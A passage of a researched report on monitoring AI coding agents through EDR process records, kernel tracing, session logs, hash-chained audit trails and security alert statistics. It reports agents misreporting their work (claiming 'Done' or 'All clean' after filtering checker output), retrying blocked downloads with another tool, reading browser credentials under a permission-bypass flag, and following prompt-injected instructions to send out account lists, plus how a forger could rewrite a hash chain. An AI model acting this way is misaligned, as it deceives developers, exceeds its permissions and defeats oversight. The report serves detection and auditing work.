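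The harmless explanation seems to fit more of the details. If the application ran on this laptop, as the names suggest, someone testing the tunnel would log in at the application's public address and fetch a summary. The Russian text is weak evidence either way, since many developers write Russian.

Elastic's researchers worked from endpoint records and do not quote any prompt. A user request such as "let me open the dashboard from my phone" would have made a harmless explanation much more likely, while an instruction the agent picked up from a downloaded file would have pointed to an attack. Even if the purpose was harmless, the tunnel exposed an internal application to anyone with the address and password, and the password appeared in the process log. Elastic therefore advises security teams to keep treating tunnels and LaunchAgents as serious even when a trusted coding agent creates them,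 and to record both explanations if the evidence supports both.

### How process ancestry identifies the agent

Every running program is a process, and nearly every process has a parent, the process that started it. When Claude Code runs a shell command on a Mac, it starts a shell, usually `zsh`, and the shell starts a program such as `curl`. For each new process, an EDR product typically records the program, its command line and its parent. An analyst who finds a suspicious `curl` process can trace its chain of parents back to Claude Code.

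A `curl` that the developer typed in an ordinary terminal window would have the same account name but a different process ancestry, because it would descend from the terminal program.

Operating systems reuse process numbers, so tracing a chain of parent processes by number alone can lead to the wrong program. EDR products therefore give each process a unique identifier. According to a detection rule by Elastic (2025), one field in Elastic Defend alerts lists these identifiers for every ancestor of the process that triggered the alert.

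A newer rule by Elastic (2026) uses this field to find alerts set off by a coding agent's activity. It searches the process records for parent processes with names such as `claude`, `cursor` or `codex` and collects their identifiers. It selects alerts that have one of these identifiers anywhere in their ancestry, so an alert about a `curl` three levels below Claude Code is still attributed to Claude Code. The rule groups these alerts by machine and agent process and reports a group if it contains at least two different detections.

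The method depends on recognising the harness by name. An agent that runs inside a general-purpose program such as Node.js appears under that program's name, so the rule needs a special case to find one such agent, OpenClaw, by its command line. Process ancestry also doesn't always separate the agent's commands from the developer's. Cursor is an editor with a built-in terminal, and commands that the developer types there also descend from Cursor. The analyst needs the log from Cursor's hooks to tell them apart.

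### Where the chain breaks

A program's process ancestry commonly breaks when `launchd` starts it, because `launchd` becomes the parent regardless of who wrote the LaunchAgent. In the Mac case, once `ngrok` ran under `launchd`, its ancestry no longer led to a coding agent. An analyst can restore such a link if file records show that a process under Claude Code wrote the LaunchAgent that names the program.

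A chain of parent processes can also break when a parent exits before its child, because macOS then assigns the child to another process, usually `launchd`. A log entry written when the child started still shows the original parent, but a list of running processes made later shows the new one.

To run a program in a container, the agent usually sends a request to a background service such as Docker's, which starts the program. On a Mac, Docker runs containers inside a Linux virtual machine, so EDR on the Mac records little more than the virtual machine itself.

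If the agent logs in to a remote machine, the processes it starts there descend from that machine's login service, and only that machine can record them. The same limit applies to remote MCP servers. Local records can show that the agent called such a server, but not what the tool did there, as *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) points out.

### One test command in two logs

This invented example continues the password-reset task. The developer has come back from a break and asked the agent to run the tests again. The harness logs one shell command, `npm test`, which it accepts at 11:30:15 under a standing permission and reports as successful at 11:30:26. During those eleven seconds, the EDR product on the laptop records the following.

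| Time | Process | Parent | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:30:15 | 5120 `zsh` | 4410 `claude` | Starts, to run `npm test` |
| 11:30:15 | 5121 `node` | 5120 `zsh` | Starts, to run the tests |
| 11:30:17 | 5121 `node` | 5120 `zsh` | Writes a test database in the project folder |
| 11:30:19 | 5121 `node` | 5120 `zsh` | Connects to the company's mail server |
| 11:30:20 | 5126 `sh` | 5121 `node` | Starts |
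| 11:30:20 | 5127 `curl` | 5126 `sh` | Starts and connects to an unknown server |
| 11:30:21 | 5127 `curl` | 5126 `sh` | Writes a file in the developer's home folder |
| 11:30:22 | 733 `backup` | 1 `launchd` | Reads the project folder and connects to a storage service |

To join the logs, the analyst selects this laptop's records from the time between the two harness events. The analyst then looks for a shell that has Claude Code as its parent and `npm test` in its command line, and keeps only that shell and its descendants. This removes the backup program, which a search by host and time alone would have attributed to the agent.

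From the harness log alone, the analyst learns that a permitted test succeeded. The EDR log shows that programs under Claude Code contacted a mail server and an unknown server, but not what anyone had asked for. The joined record answers several questions that neither log can answer alone:

- Which request led to the download? The developer's request to run the tests again.
- Did the model ask for the download? Not as a tool call of its own, because the harness log has no such call. The command came from the test code or from a package that the tests use, so those are the next things to read.
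- What did the standing permission for `npm test` cover in practice? It allowed a program to fetch a file from an unknown server and write it outside the project, with no further question to the developer.
- Did the successful test involve the real mail system? It connected to the company's server, so it may have sent real emails.

The analyst still can't tell what data went over those connections. A program that reads a file and then opens a connection may not have sent the file. Wong and Chen also note this limit.

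Niemi proposes such a join for Claude Code and Elastic Defend, using timestamp and host. That may be enough for one session on a machine with little other activity, but a developer who runs two agents at once can easily produce two matching commands in the same second. Wong and Chen argue that a wrong link can be worse than a missing one, because it attributes one agent's action to another.

After an agent declares a command, the open-source program ExecWeave searches the process records for a matching process. By default it searches for at most three seconds, and it stops sooner if the command finishes or another one follows. It creates a link only if exactly one process matches the command's program or arguments, and it marks the link as inferred. If several match, it makes no link. Missing records can still cause errors. In a test that removed the correct process and left a similar one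 in place, ExecWeave could link the command to the wrong process.

Monitors that take periodic snapshots, as ExecWeave's portable version does, can miss processes that start and end between snapshots. With a snapshot every half second, ExecWeave's portable version caught none of 30 processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds and 13 of 30 that lasted about a quarter of a second. It also made three test workloads, all heavy on files and child processes, between 62% and 409% slower at the median. A monitor that the operating system notifies of each new process avoids the gaps between snapshots.

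### AgentSight and its successors

eBPF is a way of running small programs inside the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The kernel checks each program before loading it and then runs it whenever a chosen event occurs, such as the start of a process. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, use eBPF to collect both the model traffic and the system events, without any help from the harness. Their system works in four steps:

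1. The traffic between the harness and the model is encrypted. AgentSight attaches probes to the functions that encrypt and decrypt it, and so captures the text before encryption on the way out and after decryption on the way in.
2. Other probes record new processes, opened files and network connections. A filter in the kernel keeps only events from the agent and its descendants.
3. A program outside the kernel links the model's responses to these events. It uses process ancestry, timing (a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds) and matching text, such as a file name that occurs in both the response and a later file access.
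4. A second language model reads the combined record and judges whether the actions fit the task.

The researchers tested AgentSight in three case studies. In one, an agent had to download and build a program whose README file led it to a web page with a hidden instruction. The agent followed the instruction and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model flagged the actions as not fitting the task. In another, an agent repeated the same failing web search, and the second model detected the loop. In the third, six agents worked on one code repository. AgentSight recorded 3,153 merged events and showed that the agents were delaying each other by locking files.

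These cases show that the method can work, but not how often it does. Zheng and colleagues report no error rates, so readers can't tell how many harmless sessions the second model would label as attacks.

The AgentSight paper measured the tool's overhead by timing Claude Code on three tasks, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without it. The tasks took 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4% longer with AgentSight, an average of 2.9%, so the paper's headline figure of less than 3% is true of the average but not of every task. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, later timed AgentSight on three similar tasks with five runs each and got 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%, which also average 2.9%.

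AgentSight could not have captured the system events on Elastic's Mac. According to eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight*, the documentation for the open-source version, eBPF capture works only on Linux. On macOS and Windows, the program mainly reads session files that the agents write, so the result is not independent of the harness. It also reads session files for Cursor, which it cannot trace with eBPF.

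AgentSight also relies on ancestry, so it has trouble with breaks like the one `launchd` caused. Bao and colleagues built AgentLoupe to deal with this on Linux. AgentLoupe labels each exchange with the model. The label passes to any process the agent starts, any file that process writes, and any program that later opens the file. It doesn't depend on ancestry or on a short time window.

In the main test of AgentLoupe, an agent wrote a script and an entry for the system's task scheduler. The scheduler later ran the script, opening a connection that would give an attacker control of the machine. AgentLoupe traced the connection to the exchange that had produced the script. In another test, one session planted a malicious instruction in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for agents, and a later session followed it. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file. On Elastic's Mac,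 `cat` accessed project notes, which could, in principle, carry an instruction between sessions in the same way.

The three timing tasks took 4.5%, 8.0% and 7.7% longer with AgentLoupe. AgentSight's design implies that it would miss both attacks, as Bao and colleagues say, but they leave a direct comparison to future work. They also have not measured how often AgentLoupe labels unrelated activity or loses a real link. Over-labelling is a danger on a developer's machine because many programs read the files an agent has edited.

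*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) follows files in a similar way but does not capture the model traffic, so it can connect a file to an agent's process but not to a prompt. In a scripted test, a separate monitoring script read a file that the agent's process had written and renamed, and Agent-Warden recovered the whole chain in all 30 runs of each configuration. It added between 0.2% and 3.5% to the running time of a synthetic workload.

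Cui and colleagues also describe weaknesses in Agent-Warden. When a child process ends, Agent-Warden links it to its parent, but if the original parent has already exited, the parent it records may be a system service such as `systemd`. Agent-Warden also stores its file labels in memory, so they disappear at a restart. Attackers use scheduled tasks and their macOS equivalent, LaunchAgents, to survive a restart, so tracing these still requires a permanent log of who wrote which file.

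### Whether EDR can see coding agents

*SentinelOne's Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is 'Flying Blind'* (Alspach, 2026) is an interview with the chief product officer of SentinelOne, which sells endpoint detection and response (EDR) software. Corde said of coding agents that "you can't actually see them with traditional EDRs" because they sit inside agent platforms. A week earlier, SentinelOne had presented a product that adds agent monitoring to its EDR.

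Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software can record an agent's actions and block them. Elastic Defend recorded the shells, the tunnel programs, the LaunchAgents and the permission-bypass flag on the Mac. The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Found Triggering Endpoint Security Rules Built to Catch Attackers* (2026) reports that the security company Sophos logged comparable actions by Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. In a related case from Elastic, the endpoint software blocked a Cursor session that tried to extract passwords and keys from a Mac's keychain.

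Corde's criticism of rival products also undercuts his claim, because it is an argument for the kind of visibility that EDR already has. He says that network gateways miss what an agent does to files and the operating system, and that only companies with software on the endpoint can monitor this properly. *AIDR*, by the competitor CrowdStrike, likewise calls the endpoint the only place to observe and control an agent's actions as they happen. Corde also says that Claude on a user's device effectively has the model built in, but the model runs on a provider's servers, and a gateway on that route can read the prompts.

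His claim is stronger for agents that work inside a virtual machine, where ordinary EDR on the host may record few of their individual actions. He is also right that EDR doesn't show an agent's purpose. D'Souza, whose company also sells agent monitoring, made a narrower argument to Help Net Security, that EDR products miss what the agent is trying to do, the context it uses and how its actions fit the user's wider task. The Mac case supports this, because a detailed process log was consistent with two opposite explanations.

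Field Effect, another security company, had a clearer case. It detected AMOS Stealer, malware that steals data from Macs, after a Cursor agent ran a suspicious series of commands to download and execute a file. The company notes that agents also download and run scripts in normal use, which made the attack harder to recognise. But the source was untrusted and the domain had appeared in an earlier malware campaign, so the analysts had evidence of an attack without needing to know the developer's purpose.

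Without such evidence, the prompt matters more, and one prompt can lead to many commands. *One Prompt, Ten Commands* (Trent, 2026) reports figures from BeyondTrust, which sells software for controlling access rights. Over four weeks, coding agents on its customers' machines requested about 1.28 million shell commands in response to some 132,000 prompts.

SentinelOne's new product is meant to connect each prompt to the actions that follow and to detect when an agent drifts from what the user intended. AgentSight and Niemi's join of two logs suggest that connecting prompts to actions is feasible. Detecting drift is harder because prompts are short. For example, "Add password reset to this web app" implies that the agent will need to send email, but doesn't specify whether the tests may use the company's real mail server.

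## What the logs of 45 coding sessions establish

A developer returning to a coding agent usually wants to know whether the work is finished, which is a simpler question than a security analyst would ask. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) divides that question into what the agent did, who did it, and whether the developer can trust that the work is done. The two Intel engineers looked for answers in the logs of 45 real sessions, using a prototype monitor they had built, also named Soei.

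The 45 sessions are all the transcripts still available on Khan's workstation from the agent mode of Copilot, the coding assistant in Microsoft's VS Code editor, between 23 April and 5 October 2026. The work included test software for newly manufactured chips, web portals, editor extensions and data pipelines, and the engineers invented none of it for the study.

### From records to episodes

A record is one entry in a transcript, such as a prompt, a message from the model, or the start or end of a tool call. The prototype first pairs the start of each tool call with its end to form a tool execution with a known outcome. It then groups all the records from one human prompt to the next into an episode. In the password-reset task, one episode would contain the request "add password reset to this web app" and all the reads, edits and commands up to the developer's next message.

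| Unit | Total | Average per session |
|---|---|---|
| Raw records | 102,233 | 2,272 |
| Tool executions | 20,577 | 457 |
| Episodes | 2,336 | 52 |
| Episodes in which the agent edited code | 893 | 20 |
| Code-editing episodes with no check after the last edit | 224 | 5 |

A person who spent ten seconds on each record would need more than six hours to review an average session. Spending a minute on each episode instead would take less than an hour, and reviewing only the unchecked code changes would mean opening about five episodes. Sessions varied widely around these averages. The median session spanned five and a half hours and the longest about 43 days, and the six largest transcripts contain at least 48% of the data.

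The prototype's own log is a fifth of the original size because it drops the text of prompts, messages, commands and output. It keeps the type, time and outcome of each action and a scrambled form of the file path. A reader can see that the agent edited a code file and then ran something, but not what the developer had asked for.

Dividing a session into episodes also hides connections between them. Suppose the agent edits the login code and stops, and the developer then types "now run the tests". The test run belongs to the next episode, so the first episode still counts as unchecked.

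In *Agent ATO*, Kawamoto, Higo and Kula (2026) use a smaller unit, one model response and the tool calls it triggers. Their tool shows these units as a row of coloured blocks, and clicking on a block opens its details, including the command output. They compared two runs of the same agent on the same bug. In one run, the agent repeatedly tested after editing, and in the other it made several edits without testing them. They picked these runs by hand and have not measured whether the display saves anyone time. Still, the link back to the details is valuable because a reader who doubts a summary can check it.

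### Claimed and confirmed work

For single actions, the agent's requests mostly match the tool results. In the Soei study, 40 of 3,548 requests to edit a file (1.1%) never succeeded. A monitor that logs an edit when the agent requests it would show those 40 edits as made.

Copilot's agent keeps a to-do list and ticks off items as it goes. It ticked off 322 items after editing files for them, and for 186 of these (57.8%) the log shows no check between the edit and the tick. This figure probably makes the agent look worse than it was. If a list contains "write the reset page", "write the email" and "run the tests", the agent will tick off the first two before it has tested anything, even if it then tests both properly.

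The episode is a fairer unit, since it gives the agent until the developer's next prompt to run a check. By that measure, 224 of the 893 code-editing episodes (25.1%) ended without one. A set of rules made this classification, so Khan reviewed samples of the results. He agreed with 25 of 30 "unchecked" labels and 29 of 30 "checked" labels. The corrected share adds the episodes rightly labelled unchecked to those wrongly labelled checked:

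0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 ≈ 0.234

The study's best estimate is therefore 23.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 17.1% to 35.7%.

An early version of the rules gave 42.1%, mainly because it missed many of the checks. Only 4.5% of the 3,697 checks in the final count were formal tests. In 40.3% the agent ran the program or script it had changed, and in another 20.5% it looked at the result in a browser. A monitor that searches only for test commands would report much of the checked work as unchecked.

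The "checked" label means only that a check ran. The prototype cannot tell whether the check passed, so an episode that ends with a failed test also counts as checked. Khan and Kumar K S put detecting the result first on their list of improvements. Until the prototype can do this, its labels can't show what share of the episodes ended with a successful check, let alone with correct code.

The "who" part of their question is easy to answer within one session but harder when sessions build on each other. The engineers found 24 pairs of sessions in which the later one read a file that the earlier one had written. The median gap between writing and reading was 8.8 days. A rule that links sessions only if one starts within ten minutes of the other's end found six of the 24 pairs. The prototype matches files by path, so it can wrongly link two sessions if someone rewrote the file in between. For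 a security investigation, the long gaps mean the session that introduced a flaw may be much older than the one that last used the file.

### Reports that a real test does not support

A check can run and pass without supporting the agent's claim. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports that agents gave developers about their work with the logs of the work before each report. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%). They did not count a missing test as a fault by itself, so their figure and the Soei figure measure different things.

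In one case, an agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done", but it had pushed them to a different branch from the one the developer was waiting for. Another agent reported that a service was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version. A third filtered a code checker's output to keep only lines containing "Checked" and reported "All clean", but a later run found a formatting error. The tool result in the log was genuine, but the agent's own command had removed the lines that would have shown the error.

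Yang and colleagues also built a detector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model that compares each claim with the log. It found 87% of the claims that the human annotators judged unfaithful, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model found 60% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. So software can do much of this comparison, as long as the log still contains the commands and their output.

An agent's admission of failure seems more reliable than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents that build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with their recorded actions. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 in which the agent admitted that the work was incomplete or had failed.

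### How far the Soei figures reach

The Soei sample covers one developer, one product and a rather unusual field of work. Khan was the developer in the sessions and also judged the samples. The paper describes his reviews as blind, but he drew each sample from episodes with a single label, so he presumably knew which label the rules had assigned. He could also have tested code by hand outside the agent, which the log would not record. The transcripts contain passwords and other secrets, and the engineers have not released them, so other researchers cannot repeat the analysis on the same data.

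The two engineers also argue that companies need a system like theirs before they can let agents work unattended, so a large gap between claims and checks helps their argument. But their corrections lowered the figure from 42% to 23%, and they call the study a pilot and warn that rates will differ elsewhere. They cite a benchmark study of another agent in which 10.7% of successful runs had faults such as missing checks or blind retries. The Soei study is good evidence that unchecked work was common in one developer's ordinary use, but a company that wants a rate for its own developers will have to measure it.

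### A hash chain with three entries

These counts are reliable only if nobody changed the logs. The transcripts stayed on the workstation for up to five months, and any program running under the developer's account could normally have edited them. Soei protects its own log with a hash chain.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and any change gives a different one. In a hash chain, the program computes each entry's hash from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash. Here are three entries from the password-reset task, with invented hashes of four characters (real ones are much longer):

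| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read `config/mail.env` | `0000` | `a41c` |
| 2 | Ran `npm test`, failed | `a41c` | `7e15` |
| 3 | Ran `git commit`, succeeded | `7e15` | `b923` |

Suppose that someone wants the log to show that the tests passed before the commit.

1. The forger changes "failed" to "succeeded" in entry 2. A program that checks the chain recomputes the hash of that entry and gets `c04d` instead of `7e15`, so the change is obvious.
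2. The forger replaces `7e15` with `c04d` in entry 2. Now entry 3 gives the wrong previous hash.
3. The forger corrects that too, and recomputes the hash of entry 3, which changes from `b923` to `51fa`. The chain is consistent again.

After the third step, only someone who has kept a copy of `b923` where the forger cannot reach it can detect the forgery. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling agents' permissions, makes the same point about its own log. Deleting the last entries is even easier, because the remaining ones still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), a safety system for AI agents that design genetic sequences, can therefore check its log against the latest hash and an entry count, both stored elsewhere.

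Khan and Kumar K S changed one entry in the middle of their chain, and the prototype detected it. This test matches the first step above, so it doesn't show what would happen if a forger recomputed the rest. The prototype also built its chain from existing transcripts, so if someone had edited a transcript in May, the edited version would have entered the chain as genuine.

A hash chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the agent in the example had also read a file of customer data and the harness had failed to log it, the three entries would be the same and every hash would be correct. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, states that it does not aim for completeness.

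*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem using an invented company whose agent sends emails. The agent's log is signed and chained, passes every check and lists three emails, but the company's mail gateway has delivered four from the agent's account. Only the gateway's record, which the agent does not write, reveals the discrepancy, and it does not rule out that a person sent the fourth email from the same account. The paper also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who altered a harness's log by leaving out real events and adding false ones. A hash chain over that log flagged none of the 28 alterations, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all of them.

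An outside recorder can also number the events that pass through it. According to *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating agents, a missing event then leaves a visible gap in the numbers, but only on the channels the recorder covers. Claude Code also numbers its events, which can help find events lost on the way to the company's log store. Its numbering is weaker protection against a dishonest user, because it happens on that user's machine.

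The machine should therefore promptly send each log entry to a store that neither the developer nor the agent can alter. If it does so within seconds, a forger who arrives an hour later can change the local file but not the copy. With a nightly upload, the same forger can rewrite nearly a day of entries before anyone else has seen them. Sending only the latest hash would reveal such a rewrite but would not recover the original entries.

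### What an audit trail can prove

WorkOS's *One audit trail for every coding agent, and what it proves* (2026) is unusually frank about this for a publication from a company that sells audit logging. The company's plugins send events from Claude Code, Codex and two other agents to a server that the customer runs. The laptop identifies itself with a certificate. The server looks up and adds the name of the person the laptop belongs to, along with the network address, and ignores any sender information in the event itself.

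In WorkOS's example, an agent creates a file called `goldeneye.md` and then deletes it on request. The log is good evidence that the deletion event came from a particular person's laptop, from a certain address, at a certain time, but it doesn't prove that the file ever existed. The server fills in the identity, but the content comes from the laptop, and its user doesn't need administrator rights to send false events or to stop sending events. WorkOS points out that signing the plugin would not help, because a signed program will send whatever it receives.

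False events are less worrying than missing ones, because they arrive under the sender's own name and cannot incriminate a colleague. WorkOS suggests looking for missing events by comparing the log with Anthropic's record of the tokens billed to each person. If someone has a large bill but no events, events are missing. The comparison will not catch a user who logs only half of a session.

WorkOS wants model providers to sign a receipt for each turn, and says that none does yet. It also urges agent makers to send events from their own servers to WorkOS's log. This would benefit WorkOS's business, but the reasoning is still sound because a developer cannot edit the provider's record. Customers with access to Anthropic's server-side transcripts can already check the laptop's events against them.

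Zhao and colleagues distinguish refuting a claim from supporting it. Suppose a company claims that its agents never read the production passwords last month. One authentic record of such a read refutes the claim, but a log without one supports it only if an independent recorder would have captured every read. Zhao and colleagues prove this for a model in which the audited party may omit events but never invents them. On a laptop like the one in WorkOS's example, the user can omit and invent events, so an investigator should look for a second record before relying even on an apparent refutation.

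### Hashes in place of content

Moving logs off the machine also moves any secrets they contain. In the Soei study, 1,326 raw records from 16 of the 45 sessions contained text that looked like a password or access key. Only 44 of these records were human prompts. The rest were agent messages and tool call details, because agents repeat secrets they have seen.

One remedy is to store a hash of the text instead of the text itself. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample audit entry for an agent that reads a settings file. The entry records the user, the model, the tool and the rule that allowed the call. It stores the user's request and the tool's output only as hashes, along with the output's size. The file's path and a one-line description of the step are still readable, so the entry reveals some of what the agent did. Chen and colleagues offer it as an illustration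 and have not tried it in a working system.

An investigator can use a hash to test a guess about what a logged text said, but can't recover the text from it. If the repository still has the old settings file, the investigator can hash it and compare the result with the logged hash to see whether the agent received exactly that text. A single extra space, or line numbers added by the tool, would produce a completely different hash, so a mismatch doesn't show whether the texts were nearly the same. If the developer's prompt survives only as a hash, nobody can read it to learn whether the developer asked for password-reset links that expire.

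Hashes are also poor protection for short texts. Anyone with the log can hash every four-digit code and see which one matches. Mixing a secret value into each hash prevents this, but then only people who have that value can make comparisons.

Soei's reduced log does not contain commands, and the study itself shows why an investigator may need them. Khan improved the rules by going back to the commands in the original transcripts. In one episode, the rules had classified copying a script to another machine as running it, and he noticed only when he read the raw sequence of tool calls. An investigator who had only the reduced log could not have found the error.

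WorkOS stores hashes together with short previews of prompts and commands. The previews make searching much easier, but they still expose any password they contain. The system in *aiAuthZ* encrypts the stored content and deletes it after a set period. It computes the hash chain from fingerprints of the content rather than from the encrypted text, so the chain remains valid after the deletion. The *aiAuthZ* approach seems better for a company that expects to investigate incidents, because its investigators can read the content until it is deleted.

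## Security alerts set off by ordinary agent work

An EDR product raises an alert when something on a machine matches one of its detection rules. The company's security operations centre (SOC) then decides whether the alert matters. Two security vendors have published figures on the alerts that coding agents cause. Sophos, which sells endpoint protection, looked at one week of data from its customers' Windows machines. Intezer, which sells automated alert investigation, picked out the AI-related alerts from a much larger collection and classed nearly all of them as noise. Sophos doesn't report what share of its alerts were noise, and it considers some of the activity risky whether a human or an agent is behind it. Security teams therefore have good reason to filter these alerts, but they need to know what activity they would miss by doing so.

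### One week of blocked actions

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* covers seven days in June 2026. Some of the company's rules block an action, while others silently record it. Sophos sorted the rules by the attacker's aim, using categories from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. Credential access (getting at stored passwords and similar secrets) accounted for 56.2% of agents' hits on blocking rules, and execution (running code in ways typical of attackers) for 28.8%.

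Sophos counted machines rather than actions, so a laptop where an agent retries a forbidden command 200 times counts only once. The shares don't show how many machines with agents had a blocked action, and Sophos gives no totals. The published percentages are consistent with a total as small as 73 machines, with 41 under credential access and 21 under execution. The real numbers may be several times larger, but reporting decimal places doesn't mean the sample was large.

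Credential access probably comes first partly because vendors reserve blocking for actions that legitimate programs hardly ever perform, since every mistaken block interrupts somebody's work. Few ordinary programs decrypt passwords that another program has stored, whereas starting a child process or contacting a server is far too common to block. Among the silent rules, evasion of defences made up 38.5% of the hits and command and control (the traffic between malware and its operator) 34.0%, while credential access stayed below 10%. The 56.2% therefore reflects where Sophos's software most often stops agents rather than what agents mostly do.

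### Browser automation that decrypts stored credentials

A single rule produced 42.6% of the credential-access hits. It fires when a process uses the Windows Data Protection API (DPAPI) to decrypt credentials saved by a browser. DPAPI encrypts data with a key tied to the user's account, which protects the data from other users of the machine but lets any program running under that account decrypt it. Password-stealing malware relies on this, and a coding agent has the same access because it runs under the developer's account.

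Sophos traced one example to GStack, a pack of add-on skills for coding agents. Its `/browse` skill lets the agent open and operate web pages in a Chromium browser running in the background. When Claude Code invoked the skill, it started a chain of programs that ended in PowerShell, the Windows command shell. PowerShell received encrypted data, used DPAPI (the Windows Data Protection API) to decrypt it for the current user, and returned the result. The skill presumably needed the decrypted data to open pages where the developer was already logged in.

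Sophos considers this activity almost certainly harmless but thinks the rule should have fired. The PowerShell command would look the same if a thief ran it. The command line recorded by the EDR product doesn't show what is being decrypted, because the data arrives through standard input. The harmless explanation is believable because the chain of parent processes leads back to the skill and to Claude Code.

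In a less reassuring case, Claude Code closed a running browser and started a Python script that accessed the browser's credential stores. It also ran `cmdkey /list`, which lists the credentials in Windows Credential Manager. The session used the permission-bypass flag, so Claude Code may never have asked the developer to approve any of this. Sophos writes that the credential listing alone would be enough for one of its analysts to phone the customer.

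### Codex and the second download tool

Execution rules caught another habit of agents, trying other methods after a command is blocked. One morning, Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official site, python.org, using `certutil`, a Windows tool for managing certificates that can also fetch files from the web. Sophos's software blocked the command. Codex tried again one second later with a different output path, and some ten minutes later it tried several more variations, which also failed. Three seconds after those, it switched to `bitsadmin`, a Windows tool for background downloads, and the software blocked that too.

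Attackers like both tools because they come with Windows, so attackers don't need to bring in a suspicious program. Switching from one to the other after a security product blocked the first used to be even stronger evidence of an attack, because it suggested to analysts that an attacker was working on the machine at that moment. Most malware runs a fixed series of steps, and if one is blocked, it fails or repeats that step, whereas a person reads the error message and tries something else.

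A coding agent also switches tools when a command fails, since the model reads the error text before it chooses the next command. A change of tools therefore indicates that something is reacting to the results, but not whether it is a person or an agent. Two attempts a second apart suggest software rather than a human, but attackers use agents too, so speed doesn't reliably show that the activity is harmless. The Hacker News mentions an earlier Sophos investigation of an attacker who had agents build and test malware against EDR products, with Claude Opus 4.5 coordinating the work.

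Codex probably treated the block as an ordinary failed command, and it looked for a way around it. The file was harmless, but an agent following a malicious instruction could be just as persistent. Restricting which sites the agent can reach is a better way to stop unapproved downloads than blocking download tools one by one.

### Rules from before the agents

Some of these rules are old. More than five years ago, Sophos wrote one to catch PowerShell commands that attackers had lightly disguised with a particular way of formatting text. Agents now write PowerShell with similar formatting, and Sophos has had to tighten the rule. A feature that blocks programs few other machines have run accounted for 4.1% of the blocked hits. None of the programs in the cases Sophos examined appeared malicious. When an agent compiles a new program and runs it, no other machine would have run that program before.

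Security products watch for suspicious actions because many attacks involve no malicious file. The Hacker News cites a CrowdStrike report in which 82% of detections in 2025 involved no malware, because attackers were using stolen passwords and legitimate tools. Watching for suspicious actions works only if ordinary users rarely perform them, but agents now perform them on developers' machines every day.

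More refined behavioural rules may not distinguish agents from other software. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a non-AI service. Both hold a connection open and run commands, so a rule that looks only at processes and connections cannot distinguish them. On one Windows workstation, they ran 12 synthetic agents, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless workloads, five times each. Two simple behavioural rules flagged every twin. Their own detector, which also looks at which service a program contacts and what software is installed, flagged no twins and detected each agent in most of its five runs. The test is far too small to give error rates, but the argument doesn't depend on them. An analyst needs to identify the program or the service it contacted to learn whether an agent caused an alert.

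### What Intezer found in 73,000 alerts

*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) reports that about 73,000 (0.43%) of the roughly 16.9 million SOC alerts Intezer reviewed were related to AI. This broad category includes phishing emails that use the names of AI companies and alerts about employees who give AI applications access to their work accounts. Fishbein says that developers with coding agents dominate the data, but does not give their share.

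Intezer sorted the alerts by the activity behind them. It also reports what happened to the same alerts in production, where software decided whether to close an alert (suppress it), flag it for follow-up or escalate it to a person. Applied to 73,000 alerts, the percentages give these approximate counts:

| | Share | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| **By activity** | | |
| Noise (legitimate activity that matched a rule) | 94.1% | 68,700 |
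| Genuine exposure without a compromise | 5.8% | 4,200 |
| Real attack | 0.02% | 15 |
| **By response** | | |
| Suppressed automatically | 81.7% | 59,600 |
| Flagged for follow-up (the remainder) | 12.9% | 9,400 |
| Escalated to a human analyst | 5.4% | 3,900 |

The counts in the two halves of the table do not match. Noise alerts outnumbered suppressed alerts by about 9,100, so at least that many harmless alerts remained open. Exposures and attacks outnumbered escalations by about 300, so even if every escalated alert was an exposure or an attack, about 300 more of them were left for follow-up or closed. Only 79.8% of the alerts received a benign verdict, so the software must have closed at least 1,400 that it had not judged benign. Fishbein does not report how many of the 4,200 exposures were suppressed, which would be the most useful number for judging the filter.

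None of the confirmed attacks in Fishbein's review came from an organisation's own agent. The ones it describes were phishing emails from outside. One referred to a supposed contract with Anthropic to make a large payment request look legitimate, and another invited the recipient to a fake Google Gemini advertising workspace. Alerts with alarming titles, such as one about an AI agent running the password-theft tool mimikatz, turned out to come from a developer's legitimate work or a false match by the detection rule.

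Severity labels were a poor guide to real threats. A single rule at a single customer produced 55% of all the "critical" verdicts. It flagged `Expand.exe`, a standard Windows program, as an attacker's attempt to move tools between machines, when a coding agent was setting up a shell environment. For the rules that AI activity set off most often, between 77% and 99% of each rule's alerts were harmless. The validly signed installer for Anthropic's desktop app triggered a ransomware alert at several customers.

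AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026, to nearly eight times the earlier level, according to the post. It also gives an 18-fold increase over six months. The two figures are compatible, since they equate to steady growth of about 67% and 62% a month. The 685% figure is safer to quote because Fishbein limits it to the months in which reporting was stable across regions. However, the post applies it once to the AI share of all alerts and once to the number of AI alerts. Intezer took on new customers during the study, which would inflate the number much more than the share.

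### Exposure from permission-bypass flags

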